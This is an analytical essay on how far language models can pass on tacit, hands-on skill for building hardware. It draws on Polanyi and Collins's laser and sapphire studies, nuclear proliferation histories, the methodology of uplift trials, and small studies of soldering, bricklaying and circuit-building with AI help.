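# How far language models transfer hands-on skill for building physical hardware

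## What is tacit skill, and how would we know that a model had passed it on?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person uses but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Explicit knowledge can be written down and used by someone who has never met the writer. Engineering needs both. A drawing gives the dimensions of a part, but the machinist who cuts it also knows how the tool should sound, and probably learned that by working beside an older machinist. Trades that work with metal, glass or fine wiring have long relied on apprenticeship for this reason.

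Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reopen an old question about this kind of knowledge. They learn mostly from text, but users can ask them follow-up questions and, in many cases, show them photographs of the work. If their help let novices, people with little or no practice in the work, finish a physical build that used to require an apprenticeship, schools and small workshops would benefit. It would also lower a barrier that has kept some dangerous devices out of most people's reach. To judge whether this has happened, we need some idea of what kinds of skill a build requires and what would count as proof that a model supplied them.

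### Learning to solder

Soldering fixes an electronic component to a circuit board with solder, a metal alloy that melts easily. Adafruit, an American electronics company, publishes a beginner's guide to the process. The learner heats the copper pad and the component's wire together, feeds in solder until it flows over both, then removes the iron and lets the joint cool without moving it. The guide ends with photographs of about ten common faults, most with a cause and a repair. All of this is good explicit knowledge, and a careful reader could probably use it to make a working joint in an afternoon.

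The learner still has to train hand and eye. If the solder does not flow, Adafruit tells the reader to heat the joint for another second or two. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Soldering Resources* warns students against holding the iron there for more than a few seconds, because heat damages components. The learner has to judge how long to heat the joint within those limits by watching the metal. A joint that moved while cooling can also look like one that never got hot enough, although the learner needs to change something different in each case. iFixit, which publishes repair guides, tells beginners to expect a few attempts before they get the movement and timing right, and its *Soldering Best Practices* describes a feel for good solder flow that builds up over time.

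A teacher at the next bench can also correct mistakes early. If the soldering iron is touching the wire but missing the pad, the teacher can say so before the learner repeats the error. *WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026) describes welding instructors who similarly watch a student's posture, speed, distance and torch angle and point out errors. But in a welding booth, glare and protective gear block the instructor's view and noise drowns out advice, so instructors often end up judging the finished weld instead of the movement that produced it.

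### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or quite a wrong idea, and still ride without difficulty.

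Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the small acts that make it up without focusing on them. Someone learning to feel their way with a stick at first notices jerks against the palm. With practice, they feel the objects at the far end of the stick and stop noticing the jerks. Turning attention back to the small acts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

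Polanyi argues that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. Instructions succeed only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in that effort discovers something the teacher could not say. Motion studies can identify the separate muscular acts, which helps in training, but the learner must still find the knack of coordinating them. On this account, written instructions can help but leave a gap for the learner to close, so a novice who succeeds with a manual or a chatbot does not refute Polanyi. Polanyi leaves open how wide the gap is for a given task, and whether a person can close it by practising alone.

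### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The British sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge by looking at how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argues that Polanyi's term covers three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is whatever nobody has told the learner yet. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins explains that someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear. In soldering, for example, the University of Colorado Boulder page describes a good joint as shiny and a bad one as dull, without naming an alloy. iFixit tells readers that sound joints in lead-free solder may be either. A student who used lead-free solder and knew only the first rule could spend an evening needlessly reworking good joints,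 and one sentence would correct the mistake. Text should work well for this kind of knowledge, and a model should do better than a manual because the student can describe the problem and ask. But the model must have been able to learn the missing information somewhere or infer it from things it did learn, which rules out a well-kept secret.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that the body acquires through training, such as balancing on a bicycle or steadying a soldering iron. Collins thinks that science could in principle explain such abilities, but an explanation of balance is not enough to keep a rider upright. Text can probably shorten practice by telling the learner what to practise and which fault to look for, but it probably can't replace practice. A model that sees only a photograph of the result, like the welding instructor outside the booth, can't see how the learner produced it.

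Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. Staying upright on a bicycle is somatic, but riding in city traffic also takes a sense of what local drivers expect. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how much variation in a loaf is acceptable. Workshops have many such standards, such as which scratches matter and how much play in a bearing is too much. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that this is not a prophecy. Text-based help should therefore be weakest on tasks that depend on it.

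Collins's later work complicates that last prediction. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that thorough immersion in a group's language can substitute for much of the practice. Tests in which outsiders try to pass as members by conversation alone support the idea. Language models have absorbed more language than any apprentice, but Collins denies that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that experts at the edge of a field pass on much of what they know in conversation within closed groups, often beside the apparatus, and that models have no access to this talk. If they are right, a model should be a good guide to an old, well-documented craft like soldering and a poor guide to a technique that only a few laboratories practise. The argument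 rests mainly on case studies of scientists, including gravitational-wave physicists, so it remains a prediction for workshop skills.

All three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to a learner, and Collins stresses that they usually occur together, so a novice's failure alone does not show which kind was missing. Lynch argues in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that the relational kind exposes an ambiguity in the whole contrast between tacit and explicit. This ambiguity matters in practice for language models because the same fact can be tacit for a novice who has only a manual and explicit for one who can ask questions.

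### Learned it, had it done, or would have managed anyway

Suppose a novice with a chatbot produces a working circuit board. She may have learned to solder. This is skill transfer, in which a person gains an ability and keeps it when the model is gone. Or she may have ordered the board ready-assembled from a factory, on the model's advice, and learned very little. This is skill substitution, in which a model, machine or supplier does the skilled part. Or the model may have made no difference, because she would have succeeded with a few videos instead.

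Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A teacher wants transfer. For somebody worried about dangerous devices, whether the builder learned anything matters little, because the device exists either way. Their main concern is the third possibility.

To tell transfer from substitution, we have to test learners without the help. Xu and colleagues did this with 24 novice welders, comparing instructional videos with a helmet that tracked the torch and displayed corrections during the weld. Every participant trained both ways, half starting with the helmet and half with the videos, and after each round welded six lines without live feedback. In the first test, before either group had tried the other method, the helmet-trained novices kept closer to the target movements. They had better control of speed and one of the torch angles, but there was no significant effect on the distance from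 torch to metal. The result is encouraging, but the test came straight after training and scored torch movement, not the strength of the weld. The helmet was also not a language model, and it measured the hand as it moved, which text cannot do.

Classroom experiments with language models show why the unaided test matters, because a model can raise students' scores while they use it without improving their scores afterwards. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues. On a normalised scale, a plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 0.137, but on an exam without it minutes later, they scored 0.054 lower than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor raised practice scores by 0.361 but left exam scores practically unchanged.

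Other experiments had better results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), earlier use of an assistant did no harm once participants no longer had it, and those with less education did modestly better. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports gains that were still present a week later. So language models can transfer knowledge, at least the kind a written test can measure, but these experiments don't show whether they can transfer hands-on skill.

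### Uplift, and why the other group needs the internet

The remaining possibility is that the person would have managed anyway, and testing it requires comparing them with other people. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than similar people do with the ordinary internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) uses the word this way. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. But according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the term for improvement between versions of a model, which involves no human performance.

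The comparison group should have internet access, because that is what a novice without a model would use. Soldering videos, forums and fault guides were free online long before chatbots. If we compared people who have a model with people who have neither a model nor the internet, we would credit the model with help that was already available online.

In practice, it has become hard to keep the control group in this comparison from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results, so a group with "only the internet" may get AI help without seeking it. Participants can also cheat by using AI deliberately. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where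 the control group can rarely get hold of the drug. Researchers respond with restricted laptops, blocked websites and amnesties for people who admit to cheating afterwards. A helpful model will usually look less helpful than it is if the control group uses AI, or if the study recruits people who have never used a chatbot and do not know how to question one.

A model could also help people clearly more than web search does and still teach them far less than an apprenticeship would. Measuring that difference would require a study with a third group that works beside an expert.

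### Reading a risk ratio

Trials often report uplift as a risk ratio, which is the success rate of the group with AI divided by that of the group without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event was usually a bad one.) In an invented trial, 20 of 100 people with a model finish a build, compared with 10 of 100 without one, so the ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. If each group had only 10 people, and 2 succeeded with the model and 1 without, the ratio would still be 2, but one more lucky success in the group without the model would make it 1.

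The confidence interval measures that fragility by giving the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually calculate it with a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. A common way to approximate it is to take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert the results back to ratios. For *a* successes among *n* people with AI and *b* among *m* without, the standard error is √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*), which is 0.36 in the larger trial and 1.14 in the smaller one.

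| Invented result | Risk ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 against 1 of 10 | 2 | 0.21 to 18.7 |
| 20 of 100 against 10 of 100 | 2 | 0.99 to 4.05 |
| 200 of 1,000 against 100 of 1,000 | 2 | 1.60 to 2.50 |

The smallest trial is compatible with a model that cuts success to a fifth and with one that multiplies it by eighteen, though the approximation is rough with counts this low. Even with 200 participants, the interval just touches 1, and the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110. A trial of that size may well find "no significant difference" even when the model has a useful or harmful effect. The ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate. It is 2 whether success rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

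End-to-end success means a finished result that passes a test fixed beforehand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring progress at several points rather than relying on a single yes-or-no outcome. These intermediate measures can help identify the step where novices got stuck, and perhaps the kind of knowledge they lacked. They can't replace a test of the finished object, because a person can do nine steps out of ten well and still have nothing that works.

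### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

Randomised trials, such as a 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices, give the best evidence because chance decides who gets the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Even a good trial covers only one model, one task and one set of people. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also said that finding no uplift on one route to a goal does not rule out uplift on the others.

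Supervised projects without a control group rank second. In a university course where students build a machine with AI help, someone watches the work, and we know how many students started and how many finished. But there is no similar class without the AI for comparison, and any tacit knowledge the students gain may have come from the supervisor.

A single build record (a maker's own public account in posts, video or interviews) is weaker still, because people seldom publish their failures and a self-described beginner may have years of practice in a related craft. Expert opinion is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Experts are well placed to name the hard steps, but by Collins's argument they are poor judges of what a novice needs to be told.

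This order reflects how well each kind of evidence isolates the model's contribution, but it can mislead about rare events. If one novice in 200 could finish a difficult build with a model's help, a trial with 100 people in the AI group would probably record no successes, while a single well-documented build would at least show that someone had done it.

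## Has written information ever been enough to build difficult hardware?

In the early 1970s, Harry Collins asked physicists who were trying to build the same new device how they had learned to do it. Many current claims about tacit skill in technical work go back to that study. It is also a fair test of whether written information is enough, because the builders were experts and the device was small and cheap.

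The device was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. Gas lasers then ran at low pressure, because at higher pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", solved this problem in 1968 and announced its laser in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for items any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

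In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it in the summer of 1971, and later interviewed the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He found the British builders by asking each for the names of others. He then found no more by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching citations. The laser suited the study because success was easy to recognise by whether the laser fired.

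Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, some with preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins counted twelve such links, and in four of them somebody had moved to another laboratory for a longer period. After a single visit, the visitors often built a laser that did not work, and then telephoned or visited again.

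Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

### What the articles left out

Written information fell short partly because authors held things back. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Hosts also held things back from visitors, answering their questions but volunteering nothing. One scientist claimed to have told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A visitor who did not know what mattered could therefore leave without learning it.

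In other cases, the experts had not realised what was important. Collins gives the clearest example in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has more inductance, which slows sudden changes in current. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor up near the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be, so people who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and their lasers did not work.

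Sometimes the information called for more precision than a working laser needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible, and Collins estimates that talking to its neighbours could have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

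Builders who had made one working laser could not be sure that the next would work. One group built what it believed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, but gave up when it could not find out why the copy failed. One physicist said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because these worked perhaps one day in five. Another had four theories of how the more advanced version worked that all contradicted each other.

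This case is limited as evidence because Collins says he picked a new, experimental field that would illustrate his argument well. He does not claim that nobody could have succeeded from print. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the advanced version, so a strong team could probably have built it without help. In the interview nearly fifty years later, Collins makes the stronger claim that nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory with a working laser. In the original paper, he says telephone calls also played a part, but he does not separate their effect from that of visits.

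If authors left out details on purpose, we can't tell from their readers' failures how far a complete and honest manual would have taken them. One later article came close to being such a manual, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory decided to build from it, and began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory changed the electrode material and hired somebody else to machine the electrodes. Collins published before the laboratory had finished.

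Open-source hardware projects, which publish their designs for anyone to build, are the modern equivalent of that article. Researchers could test Collins's claim by counting how many strangers finish a build from the documentation alone and noting where the others get stuck. This would cover far more people than a dozen laboratories could supply. They would have to exclude anyone who asked for help on the project's forum, since that is much like telephoning the authors.

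### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later found a slower case among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. The mirrors in these detectors need to be made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which means that it rings for a long time after being struck. A team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow could measure more than about 50 million, although laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried.

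*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University finally matched a high Russian measurement of sapphire's Q, which is higher when a crystal's vibration fades more slowly. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the surrounding air, sets the crystal ringing and records how quickly the vibration fades. Mistakes tend to lower the measured Q because they let energy leak into the thread or the clamp, and this made the high Russian figure easier to believe.

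In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it, without success. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after a further week of work they measured a Q above 100 million.

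The leader of the Glasgow group said that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a figure if several runs in a morning gave the same result. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a result. He saved time where it did no harm, for example by doing exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they had been using.

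Braginsky and two colleagues had already published some of this in a book. They wrote that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a diagram with a very short thread. But a reader could easily assume that the diagram was not to scale, and the book could not convey the right amount of fat. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, and their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

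A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so by the standard we would apply to a novice, the skill had been transferred. This does not prove that the visits were necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the Russian result independently, using a tungsten wire instead of silk.

Collins thinks that trust mattered as much as technique. The Glasgow group kept going through months of failure because they had watched Checkhov work and believed him. When he said that a change would make things worse, they tried it and it did. When he admitted to supplying the wrong crystal, they might have given up if they had trusted him less. Another physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers take so long to line up that nobody would persist without knowing that they can work.

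This led Collins to suggest that papers report how many months and attempts the first success took, and how many a practised team still needs. Writers could do this without any visits. The skill itself would remain tacit, but readers would know whether ten failures meant that they were doing something wrong or had barely started.

### Could a society forget how to build a weapon?

If some knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

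MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. They say that the people who do the work hold this knowledge, and that newcomers get it either from them or through long trial and error. If design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the knowledge would disappear, even if every textbook survived. A country that wanted such weapons again would then have to go through something like the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense.

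Their evidence for the first premise comes partly from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Decades later, designers had enormous computer programs, but those MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that they still needed judgement. By then, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

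The evidence for the second premise comes from countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, as well as first-rate physicists and Stalin's full support. It still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain, which had sent scientists to the wartime project, also took longer than the Americans and produced a noticeably different design.

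We cannot say how many years of these delays were spent relearning skills, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the material, and the Soviet Union had to do so after a devastating war. Both countries still succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that their research does not rule out people building a crude device by taking short cuts. The historical cases therefore support the claim that lost skill would make a new programme slower and more expensive, but not that it would prevent one.

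Dennis reaches a similar view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal. A programme without the necessary tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it is unlikely to stop altogether. The delay is valuable to a government that wants to intervene. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

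Dennis adds that a task can come to require less tacit knowledge, and gives two examples. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one without hiring a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his group had published many papers on it. Today a company can buy an accelerator. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. The equipment does much of what once took skill, so new users never have to learn that part.

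### Better tools or better managers

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the basic gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, has come within reach of nearly all states without foreign help. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and once-secret government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools surpassed the old requirements for building centrifuges during the 1970s and 1980s.

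*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, by the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins, reports the figure that bears most directly on Collins's claim: thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. If personal contact with an earlier builder were essential, that number should be close to zero. But these were governments, which could employ engineers and spend years on the work. Jenkins also reports Kemp's view that export controls still slow a state down, because it then has to develop and troubleshoot the technology itself. Collins would expect roughly the same of anyone working without a teacher. Enrichment is also only one stage of a weapons programme, so Kemp's cases do not show how hard the rest would be.

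Kemp does think one part remains hard, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans makes this his main explanation for how nuclear weapons projects turn out. He counts seven states that started dedicated projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded by 2012, six had failed and Iran's case was still open. The three successes took about seventeen years on average.

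The later projects did not go faster, even though technical knowledge had spread and tools had improved, which suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. Hymans blames the way the later states managed their scientists. Many of their leaders relied on fear and greed, interfered in technical decisions and valued loyalty above competence. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of one engineering team how long its first machine would take. The engineer thought two years, said one out of fear, and was given 45 days. In the rush that followed, a costly component cracked on its first test run. Iraq spent ten years and a billion dollars without producing any weapons-grade material.

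The comparison is limited because an average based on three successes is unreliable, and the states that tried after 1970 were mostly different kinds of countries from those that tried earlier. Some capable states had stopped trying. Kemp notes that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never went on to build weapons. International controls also played some part, although Hymans notes that the slowdown began about two decades before those controls became strict.

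Bad management is also hard to separate from missing know-how. Libya bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology illegally, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Hymans blames an incompetent state. The laser builders Collins studied might say that the laboratory had the parts and the papers but nobody who had done the work. Both explanations could be right, because a manager who frightens skilled people or keeps changing their task also stops them from building up experience and passing it on.

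Hiring an expert does not always solve the problem either. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter in charge of the country's nuclear programme, though Perón had no way of judging Richter's expertise. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, then learned from international ridicule that the claim was false. Hymans calls Richter part con man and part madman.

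### Militants and online manuals

Islamist militants are a closer comparison to a beginner with an internet connection than states or physics laboratories are. In *Beyond the Internet*, Michael Kenney (2010) disagrees with the many commentators who believed by the 2000s that online manuals could replace training camps. He distinguishes abstract technical knowledge, which he calls *techne*, from practical know-how, which he calls *mētis*, much as others distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. On his view, a manual can teach plenty of *techne* without providing *mētis*, so militants who relied on what they found online often lacked the ability to use it.

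Militants also faced problems that Collins's physicists did not. They could not practise openly or ask an expert to check their work, and many had little technical education. A manual that did not help them might still have helped a competent hobbyist. Kenney was also writing about fixed documents, which do not adapt to the reader.

### What changes when the instructions can answer

The builders in these studies could read a document or ask a person. A language model falls somewhere between the two, and the early cases give some idea of where it should help.

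The physicist with the capacitor on the bench is the most hopeful case. He did not know that the length of the wire mattered, so he had no reason to look it up. But he could have described his failed laser or sent a photograph of it, and an adviser who knew about the wire could have explained the problem in a sentence. Collins calls this form of relational tacit knowledge mismatched salience, and at Glasgow the two sides overcame it by watching each other work. A photograph is a poor substitute because it shows only what the learner thought worth photographing. No picture of the Glasgow apparatus would have shown that the group was giving up too early each day, although a log of their runs might have.

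A model should do worse when nobody has noticed what matters. Visitors to a laboratory can pick up a useful habit without either side realising it, and Collins lists this as one thing passed on through personal contact. A model has no laboratory habits to copy. It may also repeat mistakes in the literature. For example, a well-read adviser in 1971 would probably have told the struggling laboratory to machine its electrodes more carefully, even though banister rail would have worked.

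The people who knew all the details of the laser but had never built one are perhaps the closest equivalent to a language model in the early studies. The people they taught failed to build one. That is a bad sign for language models, but the evidence is two reports in a footnote. Unlike those informants, a model is trained on many people's accounts, including complaints from those whose builds did not work, so it may identify a fault that no single informant had met.

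A novice also has to decide when to believe a model. Checkhov earned the Glasgow group's trust by making predictions that they could check within hours. The novice can test a model in the same way if each attempt is quick and the result is clear. If an attempt takes a month, or if she cannot tell a good result from a bad one, she is closer to Perón's position, and a fluent model might keep her working on something hopeless. It could also help her by telling her that most people fail the first ten times, if somebody has recorded this.

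The laser and sapphire results may not apply to novices. The people in those studies were trained physicists who could already use a vacuum pump and an oscilloscope, and they still could not succeed from written information alone. A novice attempting something equally new would lack much more of the necessary skill. But most amateur projects use designs that are decades old, with parts and machines that reduce the skill needed, as happened with DNA copying.

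The nuclear histories suggest that missing know-how more often delays a well-run organisation than stops it. A state can carry on after losing four years, but a delay can easily end the project of someone working alone at weekends, who may give up after four failures. If a model helps mainly by shortening the search for a mistake, its effect should appear first in the number of attempts and the hours that a build takes. It would raise the success rate only where people would otherwise have run out of time, money or patience.

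## Which parts of hands-on skill can a language model convey?

A beginner who gets stuck on a circuit can search the web only for things she can name. In a study at KAIST, a South Korean university, one participant said it is hard to look up a wiring diagram symbol when you can only describe it as a "box with two arrows". Another thought the symbol for a light sensor was a diode, because both have arrows, and discovered the mistake only by watching a video.

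*Wire Your Way* (Lertjaturaphat, Rhee et al., 2026) had asked these two and ten others to build a small lamp that changes colour with the light around it. They had the official diagram and the internet but no chatbot, though Google's search results included AI summaries. Only four of the twelve got the lamp working in the time allowed, a little under an hour. The others chose the wrong resistors, misidentified the type of LED, wired the sensors wrongly or made mistakes in the code. Most of these faults came from a lack of relational tacit knowledge, the kind that a language model should be best at supplying.

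### Collecting scattered tips

Practical advice about a component or machine is usually spread over manuals, tutorials and forum threads. One KAIST participant assumed that the four pins of his LED ran ground, red, green, blue, but the red pin came first. Someone who suspects that pin orders vary can easily check, but a model can mention it to someone who asks only a vaguer question, such as why the lamp shows the wrong colour.

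A model can also combine advice that does not belong together. Participants complained that online documentation showed parts different from theirs, and that tutorials for different purposes could look alike. A model trained on the same pages may also confuse them, and a reader who sees only the combined answer can't tell that the sources disagreed.

In *LLM-based support for digital knitting machine training*, Knisely-Medina, Balegar Mohan and Jo built a chatbot from the manuals for digital knitting machines. Undergraduate fashion students with no knitting experience used it while learning to run a machine. They found it useful for terminology and basic troubleshooting, but preferred a person for complex, visual or judgement-based tasks. An expert review put the chatbot's technical accuracy at only 60%, which is a serious problem for beginners because they cannot tell which answers to ignore.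 The evidence is thin, since the interviews covered five students, but it suggests that good manuals are not enough to make a chatbot reliable.

### Answering questions as they come up

A manual gives instructions in a fixed order, which is often not the order a builder needs. A small masonry experiment at Princeton University compared fixed instructions with help on request. Eight people with little or no bricklaying experience each laid one row of bricks. Four followed a video that a professional mason had made for the experiment, and four asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for help.

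The ChatGPT users asked how long they had before the mortar hardened, whether to lay the corner bricks first and whether any tool on their list could break a brick. The video group could pause and rewind the video but could not ask it questions. When one person's misplaced brick caused trouble for the next person, the video did not explain how to recover. A mason who did not know which method each person had used rated the walls' overall craftsmanship, which averaged 5.5 out of 7 with ChatGPT and 3.75 with the video.

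With four people in each group, this difference could easily be luck, and the best-rated ChatGPT user had considerable experience in other construction work. A single video is also less than a novice could find on the open internet. The experiment does show that novices can lay a decent row of bricks from typed instructions, at least when someone has already laid out the tools and built the first few rows.

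The same study also shows that ChatGPT can leave out important details when users don't ask about them. The bricks had one face that was meant to show, as any mason would know. ChatGPT did not mention this, the users did not think to ask, and their group scored lower than the video group on brick orientation. The physicists who put the capacitor on the bench had the same problem with the length of their wire. Once the ChatGPT users had started laying bricks, they mostly stopped consulting it, and several found typing on a phone inconvenient during the work.

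### Diagnosing a fault

Many faults can keep a light from coming on. If a user tells a chatbot only that the light is off, it can do little more than list the possible faults. One KAIST participant recalled getting "very general answers that I had already checked". An experienced friend would start ruling out faults with a meter.

WireWay, the system that Lertjaturaphat and colleagues built after their first study, uses a language model to help people build and test circuits. The user draws the circuit in a design program, which passes the model a list of the parts and connections. She can click on a part to ask about it without knowing its name. Lights on the breadboard, a plastic board for assembling circuits without solder, show her which row a wire belongs in. The model can also propose a test. The user connects a wire where the lights indicate, the board applies or measures a voltage,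 and the model receives the result.

Twelve people used WireWay to adapt a circuit that contained deliberate faults. They had to replace a temperature sensor with a bend sensor and get a set of LEDs to work. Nine succeeded, in about 38 minutes on average. One participant had been struggling with the same bend sensor in her own project, because its readings were noisy and ChatGPT had recommended the wrong resistor. With WireWay, she measured the noise, made the suggested change and measured again to confirm that the noise had fallen. WireWay helped because users could check each piece of advice in seconds.

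However, WireWay works from the circuit drawn on the screen. It can measure a voltage on the physical board where the user puts a probe, but it can't detect which parts she has used or how she has connected them. One of the three people who failed had misread the coloured bands that mark a resistor's value, a mistake the drawing would not reveal. The other two could not design the small sub-circuit that the new sensor needed, even though they could ask the model about it.

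The success rate is weak evidence of uplift, because the study had no comparison group and all twelve participants had some training in electronics projects. We can't compare it with the four out of twelve in the earlier study, because the second task was different and came with working code. Lertjaturaphat and colleagues also left out three recruits. One did not understand the task in time, and in another's session the model missed a fault it should have found. If we counted those two as failures, the result would be nine out of fourteen.

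Photographs could give a model some of the information about the board that the drawing leaves out. In the masonry experiment, one ChatGPT user photographed the finished wall and asked whether it was right. The model approved it in general terms and added some tips on quality, which the user partly followed. A mason checking the wall in person with a spirit level would have told the user more.

### Reading a datasheet

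A datasheet is a manufacturer's description of a component's limits, pin layout and electrical behaviour. It can run to dozens of pages, of which a hobbyist may need three numbers. Language models should be well suited to helping with datasheets, because the information is already written down and the hard part is finding it and understanding the terms. A WireWay user can ask which pin of a timer chip does a certain job and see the right row light up. None of these studies tested datasheet reading separately, so we don't know how often models get it wrong.

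Even with a correct reading, a builder may not know what to do with the part on the bench, because individual components vary and the rest of the circuit affects them. One WireWay user, who had thirteen years of experience with such circuits, distrusted the value the model gave for the bend sensor, and he did have to change the resistor a couple of times. A novice would probably have accepted the number and looked for the fault elsewhere.

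### Putting an expert's habits into words

In all these cases, somebody had already written the useful information down. Polanyi's harder problem is that experts can do things they can't explain. A model might get around this problem by studying what experts do instead of asking them.

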